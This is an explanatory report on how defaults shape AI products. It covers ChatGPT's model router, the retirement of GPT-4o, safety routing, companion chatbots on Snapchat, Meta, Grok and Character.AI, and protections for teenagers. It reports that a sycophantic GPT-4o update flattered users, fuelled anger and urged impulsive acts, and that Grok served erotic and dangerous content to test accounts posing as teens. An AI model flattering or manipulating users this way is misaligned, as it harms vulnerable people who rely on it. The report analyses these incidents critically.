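A new chatbot user is in a similar position when asked about memory or a companion character on the first day. If the feature stayed off for a few weeks and the product then asked clearly whether they wanted it, the user could judge whether they had missed it. Starting with it on would give them more experience of it, but they might also grow attached to it, which is unlikely with Bing. Willis considers a required period in the default as one way to make protective defaults stick, although she warns that such rules also restrict people's choices.

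### AI features and training data

Beignon and colleagues found that companies used many of the banks' techniques to promote AI features. Adobe Photoshop showed users a pop-up about its AI tools, then suggested the same tools in a second box after they closed it. In Notion, an app for notes and documents, pressing the space bar opened the AI assistant, while other commands needed a slash. Each new Notion database came with an AI summary field that the usual delete option didn't remove. YouTube dubbed videos automatically, and the researchers found a way to turn this off for single videos but not for all of them.

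The same companies can be much quieter about settings they would rather people didn't change. Beignon and colleagues found that apps that let users keep their data out of AI training did not tell them about the option and very often hid it among other settings. The researchers are mainly concerned with AI's environmental impact and don't claim that designers meant to cause harm, but they also point to a commercial motive. Companies have invested heavily in AI and need people to use it, partly to justify higher prices. In January 2025, Microsoft announced increases of 30% for family subscriptions to Microsoft 365 and 43% for personal ones.

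Regulators set a protective default for overdrafts, and banks had to persuade people to leave it. Most of these AI features had no protective default. If a law made them opt-in, companies would already have the pop-ups and repeated suggestions to move users off the new default.

Companies sometimes change a default without such a law. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent snapshots of the screen so users can search for things they saw earlier. Security researchers warned that the snapshots could expose sensitive information to anyone who broke into the computer. In June, before releasing the feature, Microsoft said Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on.

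Until August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did not train its models on chats from personal accounts by default. That month, it asked users to accept new terms on a screen where the switch that allowed training was already on. Users could turn it off, but those who accepted without changing it agreed to training. OpenAI's equivalent setting is also on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts.

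The difference may reflect what each company stood to lose. Recall kept its snapshots on the user's computer, so making it opt-in meant that fewer people used the feature, but Microsoft lost no training data. A security scandal could have damaged the reputation of Windows. For a company that trains AI models, every user who leaves the setting on is a source of data, and few people will notice any harm from it.

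OpenAI's more cautious default for business customers supports this reading, since a company's conversations would probably be at least as useful for training as a student's. A business has much more bargaining power than a person with a free account because it can have a lawyer read the terms and take a large contract elsewhere.

### What protects a default from the company

Outside control worked well for Apple's prompt but would be harder to arrange for a chatbot. Apple could withhold the identifier because its own software created it. A phone maker can similarly stop a chatbot from using the microphone or reading the user's photos. It can't stop an AI company from training on a conversation or making the replies more flirtatious, because both happen on the company's own servers. A parent can control whether a teenager's settings can be changed, as on Instagram, but the company still decides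 how well the filter works.

Reducing the profit is more promising where no outsider can control the setting, because a company has little reason to fight a default if the opposite setting earns it almost nothing. For instance, a ban on personalised advertising to teenagers would remove one reason to want memory switched on in their accounts. This works only if the rule covers the main source of profit. A company that earned nothing from advertising might still want memory on because it keeps people subscribed.

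A limit on repeated requests is easier to write and to check. Apple doesn't let an app show the prompt again after a user refuses. The same rule for an AI feature would replace "maybe later" with "no", and people could still turn the feature on in the settings. It would also need a rule on wording, because TCF allegedly got most of its new customers to agree the first time it asked.

Willis doubts that a default can survive a determined opponent without a good deal of regulation like this, and she points out that the extra rules start to restrict choice, which defaults were supposed to avoid. The overdraft data suggest that she may be a little too pessimistic about companies. In a trade association's survey, 41% of community banks said they decline card payments and cash withdrawals that an account cannot cover, even though they have the same opportunity as other banks to let them through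 and charge a fee.

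## How does the default model shape what users encounter?

Most people use whichever model a chatbot gives them, so a company that replaces its default model changes what nearly all its users read. ChatGPT is the best-documented case. When users had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, fewer than 1% of free users used one on a given day. That rose to 7% after software began choosing the model for them. In April 2025, an update made the default model so sycophantic that it encouraged users' anger and doubts, and OpenAI took about four days to withdraw it. But a safer default did little for people who later made an effort to get an older, warmer model back. OpenAI now also has a safety system that can override the user's choice of model.

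### From a menu to a router

A reasoning model works through a question step by step before it answers, which takes longer but helps with hard problems. Before August 2025, ChatGPT defaulted to GPT-4o, a faster model, and users who wanted a reasoning model had to choose one from a menu with names such as o3 and o4-mini. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Willison (2025) blamed the confusing menu for keeping many people on GPT-4o, which was by then a year old.

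OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router based its choice on the type of conversation, how hard the question was, which tools it needed and what the user asked for. Typing "think hard about this" could be enough to get the reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred.

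Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of people using a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The earlier figures show that people rarely left the default. On a typical day, 93% of Plus subscribers didn't use a reasoning model, although their plan included several. This daily figure overstates how many subscribers always stayed with the default, because someone who used o3 only on Sundays would be counted as a reasoning-model user on just one day in seven.

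The increase is harder to attribute to the router, because a lot else changed that week. The reasoning model was new, so some people would have been trying it out. OpenAI removed the older models at the same time, so nobody could stay on GPT-4o. It was also changing paying users' reasoning limits, and Altman told them to expect 3,000 uses a week, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could still select the reasoning model by hand, so their 24% includes both manual selection and automatic routing.

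The figure for free users is easier to interpret, since they had no model menu after the launch and could get reasoning only if the router selected it or they asked for it in a message. The router probably explains much of their increase. But three days of data can't show whether the increase lasted, and OpenAI was still extending full reasoning to free accounts, so the eventual share could have been higher. The other 93% didn't necessarily reject reasoning, since many of them may just have asked easy questions.

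### The update of April 2025

The router changed which model answered. A few months earlier, OpenAI had changed the default model's behavior, and users had no menu option to avoid that change.

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations about going hungry at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

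The problem came partly from how OpenAI trains its models. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

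OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. It has since called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Not all of them will have opened it during those four days, but if they had, and 0.15% were emotionally attached to the chatbot, as OpenAI estimated that October, the update would have reached 750,000 attached users.

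Users had little chance to opt out of the change because few knew about it. OpenAI expected it to be subtle and announced it only in a release note. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing for saving memories and better problem-solving in science and mathematics, but does not describe what users noticed.

The episode shows the risk of choosing defaults by popularity. If users like a model because it agrees with them, a trial that compares two versions by user preference can't detect the problem. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. The test used prompts designed to provoke flattery, so neither figure is the rate in ordinary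 conversations.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 without a transition period, and conversations that people had started with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. For most users this was just a new default, but some protested loudly. The next day, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers.

At first, Plus users had to change a setting to get GPT-4o back. *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* describes opening the general settings from the profile menu, switching on "Show legacy models" and then picking GPT-4o from the main menu. By 12 August, all paying users had GPT-4o in the menu without changing the setting. Free users could return to their old default only by buying a subscription.

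People wanted GPT-4o for several reasons. One Reddit user, whom Willison quotes, relied on it for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. Another, in a post with 10,000 upvotes that Platformer quotes, said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user was willing to accept GPT-5 but wanted to make that decision themselves, and thought OpenAI underestimated how attached people become.

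These accounts show that people valued GPT-4o, but not whether it was good for them. Someone who feels better after talking to an agreeable chatbot may have received real support or only heard their own views repeated. Days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". But removing the model could also do harm. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who pointed out that people already relying on ChatGPT for life advice could experience the sudden change as a loss.

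Altman had promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement on 29 January and retired the model on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The announcement gives that share but not the number of people. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Willison, and 1 billion in August 2026, according to OpenAI, so 0.1% of weekly users is between 700,000 and 1 million people. The number on any single day was probably lower, because fewer people use ChatGPT in a day than in a week.

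The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because only paying users had that option in ChatGPT's ordinary consumer version. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

The people who chose GPT-4o were also unusual in that they paid, knew the old model was still available, and preferred it to the one OpenAI recommended. OpenAI says they liked its warmth and conversational style, or needed more time to move creative work to another model. Some were probably writers with no attachment to it, but others will have been the people a less agreeable default was meant to protect. An average can hide such a small group, as in the companion example. Nearly everyone no longer used GPT-4o, but a large share of the most attached users could still have been choosing it.

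OpenAI could have learned whether retiring the model helped or hurt these people by removing it a few weeks early for a randomly chosen group and comparing how they were doing with the rest. Instead, it set one date for ordinary accounts. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose) until 3 April.

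After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept offering it to software developers, who could build it into their own apps. Willison had predicted in August 2025 that a "small but determined" group might move to such apps. Anyone who did so would have been using the model without the protections that OpenAI had built around it in ChatGPT.

### When the system overrides the choice

In September 2025, when GPT-4o was back in the model menu, OpenAI started testing a safety router that could send a message to a different model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

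In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said it could switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI had designed to take extra care, when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the router judged each message separately and the switch was temporary. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first described the system more narrowly, as being for moments of "acute distress".

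On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and reported that it now handled conversations with people in distress as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model if the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning, so that people got a helpful answer sooner. OpenAI's release note gives no figures for the comparison. Such tests also measure the quality of the model's answers, and a better answer doesn't guarantee that the user is better off.

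In the exposure formula, a safer default lowers only d, the risk for people who keep it. Safety routing can also lower a, the risk for people who have switched away from the default, including those who sought out GPT-4o, but it partly overrides their choice of model.

Many paying users objected. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". A Plus subscriber wrote in the forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that they could not keep a chat on GPT-4o although they were paying for it, and asked whether OpenAI planned an opt-out.

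The complaint about secrecy was largely justified. Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", so users had to suspect a switch before they could find out. A few weeks earlier, Altman had said ChatGPT would begin to show which model was answering each query. Outsiders also have few ways to check. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4 already had a router.

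OpenAI may have had a decent reason not to tell users when it switched them to a safety model. A person who has just confided something painful could take a notice about the switch as a rebuke and stop talking. But a small label with the model's name under every reply would inform users without singling anyone out.

A safety router also affects many people who are not in danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of every million messages come from someone in acute distress, and that the router catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would reroute 900 messages correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so about 92% of rerouted messages would come from people who were not in acute distress. Any system that detects something rare has this problem, and widening the trigger to all emotional topics makes it worse. A mistaken switch does little harm if the second model answers just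 as well, but it is more of a nuisance to someone in the middle of a task, such as a novelist writing a sad chapter.

### Reasoning becomes opt-in again

OpenAI has since removed the original router in stages but kept the safety one. On 11 December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan to a reasoning model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say the change was "to maximize choice", because people could still select reasoning from a menu of tools. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed it to cost. The Decoder pointed out that most users don't want to wait for a slow answer. All three explanations could be true, but the first is the least convincing on its own, since OpenAI could have kept the router and let users turn it off. Paying users had such a switch by mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5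 in ChatGPT*.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic model switching until 14 September 2026. According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT no longer switches models on those plans even when asked to "think harder", though it can still do so for safety.

Free and Go users now get GPT-6 Luna by default. In August 2026, when its predecessor GPT-5.6 Luna became their default, OpenAI also gave them unlimited text chats and a Think button. Pressing the button makes Luna spend longer on a question but doesn't switch to the larger Sol model. Reasoning is therefore opt-in for free users, as it was before August 2025, but the button is easier to find than o3 was in a list of model names. If free users press it as rarely as they used the old menu, fewer than 1% will get reasoning on a given day.

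Removing the router could have tested its effect better than introducing it did. The December change can't isolate that effect because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the same day. The September change is more promising because the main chat model stayed the same. OpenAI could compare how many Plus subscribers used reasoning in the weeks before and after, although they may also have been trying out the effort slider they got in August.

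For most free users, the quality of the default model probably matters more than the Think button. OpenAI found that moving from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna cut the share of answers containing a factual error by about 62% on prompts about finance, medicine and law. People who never press Think benefit from that improvement, but they are also affected when a new default gets worse at something. GPT-6 Luna's weaker results on hard self-harm tests therefore matter even though OpenAI offers better models to paying users.

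### The default tone

A company can also change how a chatbot talks without replacing the model. After releasing a sycophantic update, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised more choice. GPT-5 came with four opt-in personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI later renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient. In December 2025, it added separate controls for traits such as warmth.

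These controls are a compromise between keeping GPT-4o and making everyone accept the new manner. An adult who misses the old warmth can ask for more of it from a newer model with better safety training. OpenAI cited the controls as one reason it could retire GPT-4o, and said the first four personalities met its internal standard for avoiding sycophancy. But a warm tone that doesn't flatter someone could still encourage them to rely on the chatbot, so meeting that standard doesn't show that the Friendly setting is safe for a very lonely person.

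Meanwhile, the tone that people get without choosing keeps changing. OpenAI's release notes list four adjustments in less than two months of 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI changed in the fast model's tone |
| --- | --- |
| 22 January | More conversational and better at adapting to the context |
| 10 February | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | Fewer unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrases |
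| 16 March | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |

The last change may matter most for people who find it hard to stop chatting, because a teaser at the end of an answer invites them to send another message. Removing it from the default helps people who would never look for a setting. But the notes include no measurements of how any of the four changes affected the time people spent talking to ChatGPT or their reliance on it.

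Other companies have also given their chatbots a fairly neutral default tone and a few alternatives. Microsoft added Creative, Balanced and Precise styles to its Bing chatbot in March 2023, with Balanced as the default. Anthropic introduced Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles for Claude in November 2024 and kept Normal as the default. Claude and Google's Gemini have had model menus with one option preselected, much like ChatGPT before the router. ChatGPT's figures may not apply to Claude and Gemini, since people who seek out a less famous chatbot may be more used to choosing a model.

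## What happens when AI companions are pinned, promoted or switched on?

When a company puts an AI companion in front of all its users, the companion reaches many young people who would never have looked for one. In 2023, Snapchat pinned a chatbot to the top of everyone's chat list. Meta and Character.AI also gave teenagers AI characters to talk to, but later withdrew them. xAI's Grok let test accounts posing as teenagers reach companions made for erotic roleplay. It is much less clear whether these defaults caused harm, because although regulators and families have alleged serious harm to young users, the public evidence consists mainly of individual cases and tests with fake accounts.

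| Product | What users got by default | Who got it | Who could remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| My AI in Snapchat | A chatbot pinned to the top of the chat list | All users from April 2023 | Paying subscribers |
| Meta's AI characters | A limited group of characters | Teenagers, until early 2026 | Parents, under a plan that Meta overtook by withdrawing the characters |
| Grok's companions | Characters that include erotic roleplay | Adults, and teenagers whom Grok took for adults | Unclear; Kids Mode failed in tests |
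| Character.AI | Open-ended chat with characters | All users until November 2025, adults since | The company, which withdrew it for under-18s |

### My AI at the top of the list

Snap launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology, in its messaging app Snapchat on 27 February 2023. It was first available only to paying Snapchat+ subscribers, and Snap gave it to everyone else on 19 April. My AI appeared at the top of the chat list, and users without a subscription could not remove it, according to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The decision cites an internal Snap document from April 2023 in connection with the idea of My AI as an "AI best friend".

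Changing most defaults takes time or attention, but a 14-year-old who found My AI too tempting had to pay a monthly fee to get it out of sight. Snap had a commercial reason to keep the chatbot visible, because the company searched messages to it for signs that a user wanted to buy something and used these to show advertisements in the chatbot and elsewhere in the app.

Snap launched My AI in two stages, first as a paid opt-in and then pinned for everyone, so its users in the two stages can be compared. The published decision redacts the numbers of users but gives these percentages for the UK.

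| Group | Share aged 13–17 |
| --- | --- |
| Daily Snapchat+ subscribers, March 2023 | 25.5% |
| Daily My AI users, 1 March to 18 April 2023 (subscribers only) | 35.5% |
| Monthly My AI users, April 2023 | 13% |
| Daily Snapchat users, as Snap reported in May 2024 | 14.5% |

While My AI was only for subscribers, a teenage subscriber was about 1.6 times as likely as an adult subscriber to use it on a given day:

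**(35.5 ÷ 64.5) ÷ (25.5 ÷ 74.5) ≈ 1.6**

This fits the idea that some of the people a protective default is meant for are also the keenest to have the feature. The support is modest because young people aren't necessarily lonely or in crisis, the subscribers were Snapchat's most engaged users, and the two percentages cover slightly different weeks.

Once Snapchat had pinned the chatbot for everyone, teenagers' share of My AI users was close to their share of all Snapchat users. The pin may have brought in many adults who would not have paid for a chatbot. But the April figure counts anyone who used My AI at least once that month, and some will have sent a single message to find out what it was. Teenagers could still have made up a much larger share of daily users. Snap gave the ICO the teenage share of daily users for September 2023, which would help settle this, but that figure is blacked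 out too.

The number of teenagers using My AI can rise even if their share of its users falls. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). If a third of them used My AI in a month (an invented figure), 13% of those users would be 910,000 teenagers. Before the April launch, the number could not have exceeded the number of teenagers with a Snapchat+ subscription.

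### What the regulators did about My AI

The ICO investigated whether Snap had properly assessed the risks to users' data before launching My AI, as British law requires. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice that, if confirmed, would have required Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced a better assessment.

Snap's first four assessments rated the remaining risk to 13- to 17-year-olds as "high" and recorded that Snap accepted it. Snap told the regulator, the ICO, that it had meant "medium" and that nobody had noticed the mistake from one version to the next. The ICO pointed out that Snap had repeated this important error four times in a process Snap called rigorous, but it accepted the explanation.

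Snap submitted a fifth and much more detailed assessment in November 2023, and in May 2024 the ICO decided that it had no grounds for enforcement. The new assessment included the risk that teenagers might rely too much on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. It treated the pin as a privacy problem, because users who could not remove the chatbot might wrongly assume that it processed their data even if they never wrote to it.

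When the ICO (2024) closed its investigation into Snap's My AI, an ICO director called the investigation a "warning shot for industry". It led to a better risk assessment, but the chatbot stayed pinned. The ICO did not rule on whether Snap had judged the risks correctly, so its decision is weak evidence that My AI was safe. Beignon and colleagues (2025) still included the pinned chatbot among their examples.

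American regulators made stronger accusations but published less. On 16 January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) mentions alleged "risks and harms to young users" but describes none of them. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson opposed the complaint, writing in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) that it misinterpreted the law on unfair business practices and conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. Snap replied that the FTC "lacks concrete evidence", according to Ward and Chiacu's Reuters article, *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot*.

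Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the FTC kept the complaint confidential. To refer it to the Justice Department, the FTC needed only "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to break it. It is unclear what the department has done with it since.

### Meta's off switch

In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with its AI characters, which are chatbots with different personalities. Parents would also be able to block individual characters and see which topics their children discussed. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that teenagers could already talk only to a limited group of characters, which focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies and avoided romance.

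Under the plan, the characters would have been on by default, and parents could have turned them off. Like Instagram's optional parental controls, this option would have changed nothing in families that didn't use it.

The switch would also have left Meta's general assistant available, with default protections for teenagers, and parents could not turn it off. A teenager who lost access to the characters could therefore take the same worries to the assistant. This might be safer, since Meta did not build the assistant around a personality, but people can also come to rely on a general chatbot.

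On 23 January 2026, before it had delivered the switch, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks while it built a new version. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenager's birthday and anyone Meta suspected of being a teenager based on its age prediction. Adults kept their access, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*.

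Meta said it wanted to offer a better experience. Oreskovic notes that the company disclosed the pause quietly, in an update to its October post, days before a New Mexico trial over whether its platform had put children at risk of sexual exploitation. The disclosure also came seven months before Meta settled with the states over its apps' effects on teenagers. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that legal pressure played a part.

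The pause probably reduced exposure to the characters far more than the switch would have for the teenagers it covered, because it didn't depend on what parents did. It could not help teenagers whom Meta mistook for adults. Meta gave no figures in either version of its post for how many teenagers had been using the characters, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

As of July 2026, Meta had not updated its post to say that the characters had returned. The company has said that the new characters will stick to topics like sports and education and come with parental controls. Meta probably intends the characters to be on at first, since the controls will let parents turn them off, but its announcements do not specify the default.

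In October 2026, Meta began letting parents who turn on supervision in the Meta AI app see the topics their teenager had asked about in the past seven days, but not the conversations themselves. These parents can also move the teenager from the default 13+ setting to a stricter one (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

### Grok's adult default

Grok, xAI's chatbot, offers companion characters as well as text chat, voice chat and image generation. Common Sense Media (2026) tested it with accounts representing teenagers in the mobile app, on the website and through Grok's public account on X, and found that it did not effectively identify teenagers. They could easily reach everything adults could, including erotic roleplay companions with game-like mechanics and a "Conspiracy Mode" that changes how Grok answers.

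Grok also has a Kids Mode, but with it on, Common Sense Media still got sexually violent language, biased answers and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. If Kids Mode is nearly as risky as the ordinary mode, turning it on by default for every child would achieve little until xAI fixed it.

xAI also used payment as a safeguard. After people had used Grok to make illegal sexual images of children, the company put the image feature behind a paywall instead of removing it, according to Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media. A paywall keeps out casual users and leaves the feature to those who want it enough to pay. On Snapchat, by contrast, paying was how a user could get rid of a chatbot. In both products, people who did not pay had to live with the company's choice, but only xAI's version limited access to the risky feature.

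Common Sense Media's published summary gives no failure rates for Kids Mode. The testers were looking for failures, so their results, like those of the Instagram audit, don't show what most teenagers encounter. But a teenager who wants an erotic companion would also look for such failures, so the tests may be fairly realistic for that group. xAI may also have changed Grok since January.

### After Character.AI withdrew teen chat

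Snapchat added its companion to a messaging app, whereas Character.AI is mainly for talking to characters. Before the company restricted teenagers, it had 20 million monthly users, most of them Generation Z or younger, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. They spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting, compared with 70 on Instagram and 95 on TikTok. The company already had a separate model for under-18s and warned users against excessive use.

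In November 2025, after several lawsuits from families, Character.AI removed open-ended chat for users under 18. This was stricter than making chat opt-in, because neither teenagers nor their parents could turn it back on.

Many children stayed on the platform. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) cites company court filings from October 2026, almost a year later, that describe about 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children. The filings also mention about two hours of use a day, but KQED's article doesn't make clear whether that figure is for the children or for all users, or which features the children use. The company presumably can't count children who passed as adults, and those children may still have open-ended chat.

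If the two hours apply to all users, average use per person has risen by half since the company reported 80 minutes, while the number of users has fallen by 40%. That could happen if casual users left and the heaviest ones stayed. But the fall is uncertain, because Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a court notice from state attorneys general that same month still gave a figure of more than 20 million monthly users. Character.AI had also added advertising and switched to cheaper AI models, which could have driven away adults.

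It is even harder to find out what teenagers did after they left. Some may have stopped using companions, while others may have turned to a general chatbot, opened an adult account or moved to a competitor. Two months after Character.AI's restriction, Common Sense Media found that a teenager could easily reach the companions on Grok, a competitor.

Whether shutting teenagers out of a companion app makes them safer depends on where they go next. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 vulnerable teenagers use such an app, and 10% of them, or 100, have a worrying conversation within three months. The app then shuts out all 1,000. Those who give up companions have a 2% risk of such a conversation in ordinary chatbots, while those who move to an app with weaker protections have a 20% risk. If 30% move, the number with a worrying conversation is 1,000 × (0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02), or 74, so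 the restriction helps. If half move, the number is 110, so it does harm. With these risks, the restriction makes things worse once more than about 44% move. If the other app were only as risky as the first, the restriction would help as long as anyone gave up companions.

Withdrawing a companion may also hurt the users who depend on it. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented a mother in a lawsuit against Character.AI, was concerned about the effect on young users who had become emotionally dependent. It also objected that the company had left the features that encourage dependence in place for adults. The first objection is a reason to withdraw companions gradually and with support, and the second is a reason to change the product, but neither is a reason to let new teenage users start.

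### A bankruptcy with several causes

Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it was looking for a buyer under court supervision, expected to finish by late November or early December, and would close the platform if it found no suitable bid. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

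Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that Character.AI said in its filings that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Other companies might still conclude that protecting teenagers ruined it, because the company also blamed legal and regulatory trouble, and its chief executive told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating it.

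Character.AI's restriction on teenagers may have cost it some revenue, but the company was losing money long before that. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites filings showing that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, which would not have covered the computing, let alone staff and lawyers.

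A sale could also undo the restriction. A buyer might want to readmit teenagers, though it would have to follow some states' laws on companion chatbots. On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. They have reserved the right to object. If nobody buys the platform, adults who are attached to a character will lose it too, as ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o.

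### From exposure to harm

Several families allege that Character.AI's chatbots contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm. Chat logs can be strong evidence about one child, for example if a chatbot encouraged someone who had talked about dying. But a count of such cases can't show how much a product raises the risk. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, 2,000 of 20 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it caused 100 more deaths, the total would rise by only 5%, which nobody could notice without knowing who had used it.

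Character.AI's age limit offers a better way to measure harm. Only users aged 18 or over can have open-ended chats, so researchers could compare loneliness, sleep and self-harm among users just under and just over 18, who are otherwise very similar. Turning 18 changes other things too, such as whether people live at home, so researchers would need to check whether the gap between the two groups was different before November 2025, when both could chat.

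Snap was already releasing My AI in stages, so it could have run an even cleaner test by pinning the chatbot for a random half of its users and leaving the other half to search for it. After a few months, comparing the two groups would have shown how much the pin increased use and whether teenagers with the pinned chatbot were worse off.

Such studies might also find benefits. For example, a shy teenager may practise a difficult conversation with a character before having it with a friend. If a companion helps some users and harms others, the average effect could be close to zero, so researchers would have to study separately the users who were lonely or unwell at the start. They would also have to follow users for months, because a teenager who loses a companion might feel worse for a few weeks but better by the end of the year.

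## Do default protections for teenagers work in AI chatbots?

Some default protections for teenagers work. The most detailed evidence is about ChatGPT for Teens, the set of protections OpenAI has applied to users under 18 since August 2026. In an outside test, the chatbot refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay and generally did not help with self-harm. But test users who had registered as adults never got the teen protections, even after saying they were 13, and teenagers could easily leave a study mode a parent had scheduled. When a message called for outside help, about a quarter of the replies named no hotline, professional or other medical resource. OpenAI disputes several of the results, and its objection to the test of parental alerts is partly convincing.

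### How the protections apply

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and interface features, not a separate app or model. OpenAI turns it on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this happens automatically if the user states an age in that range or if age prediction estimates that the user is under 18. The prediction draws on the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, the topics they discuss and their stated age. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can leave ChatGPT for Teens by verifying their age with an outside company.

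In the teen version of ChatGPT, the "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on, and the teenager can't turn it off. OpenAI has also written stricter rules for how its models should talk to under-18s. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. No setting turns these rules on or off, so they are closer to safety behavior trained into the model than to a default.

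The remaining protections depend largely on a parent, who has to create an account and link it to the teenager's. A linked parent can schedule Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode, which gives hints and questions instead of answers. OpenAI may also alert the parent if a conversation suggests suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. Since July it has done the same when it deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats, as announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (OpenAI, 2026). Teenagers without a linked parent still get the content filter, but they have to schedule their own hours, and nobody receives alerts. Teenagers choose whether to link their accounts and can unlink them at any time.

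### The test

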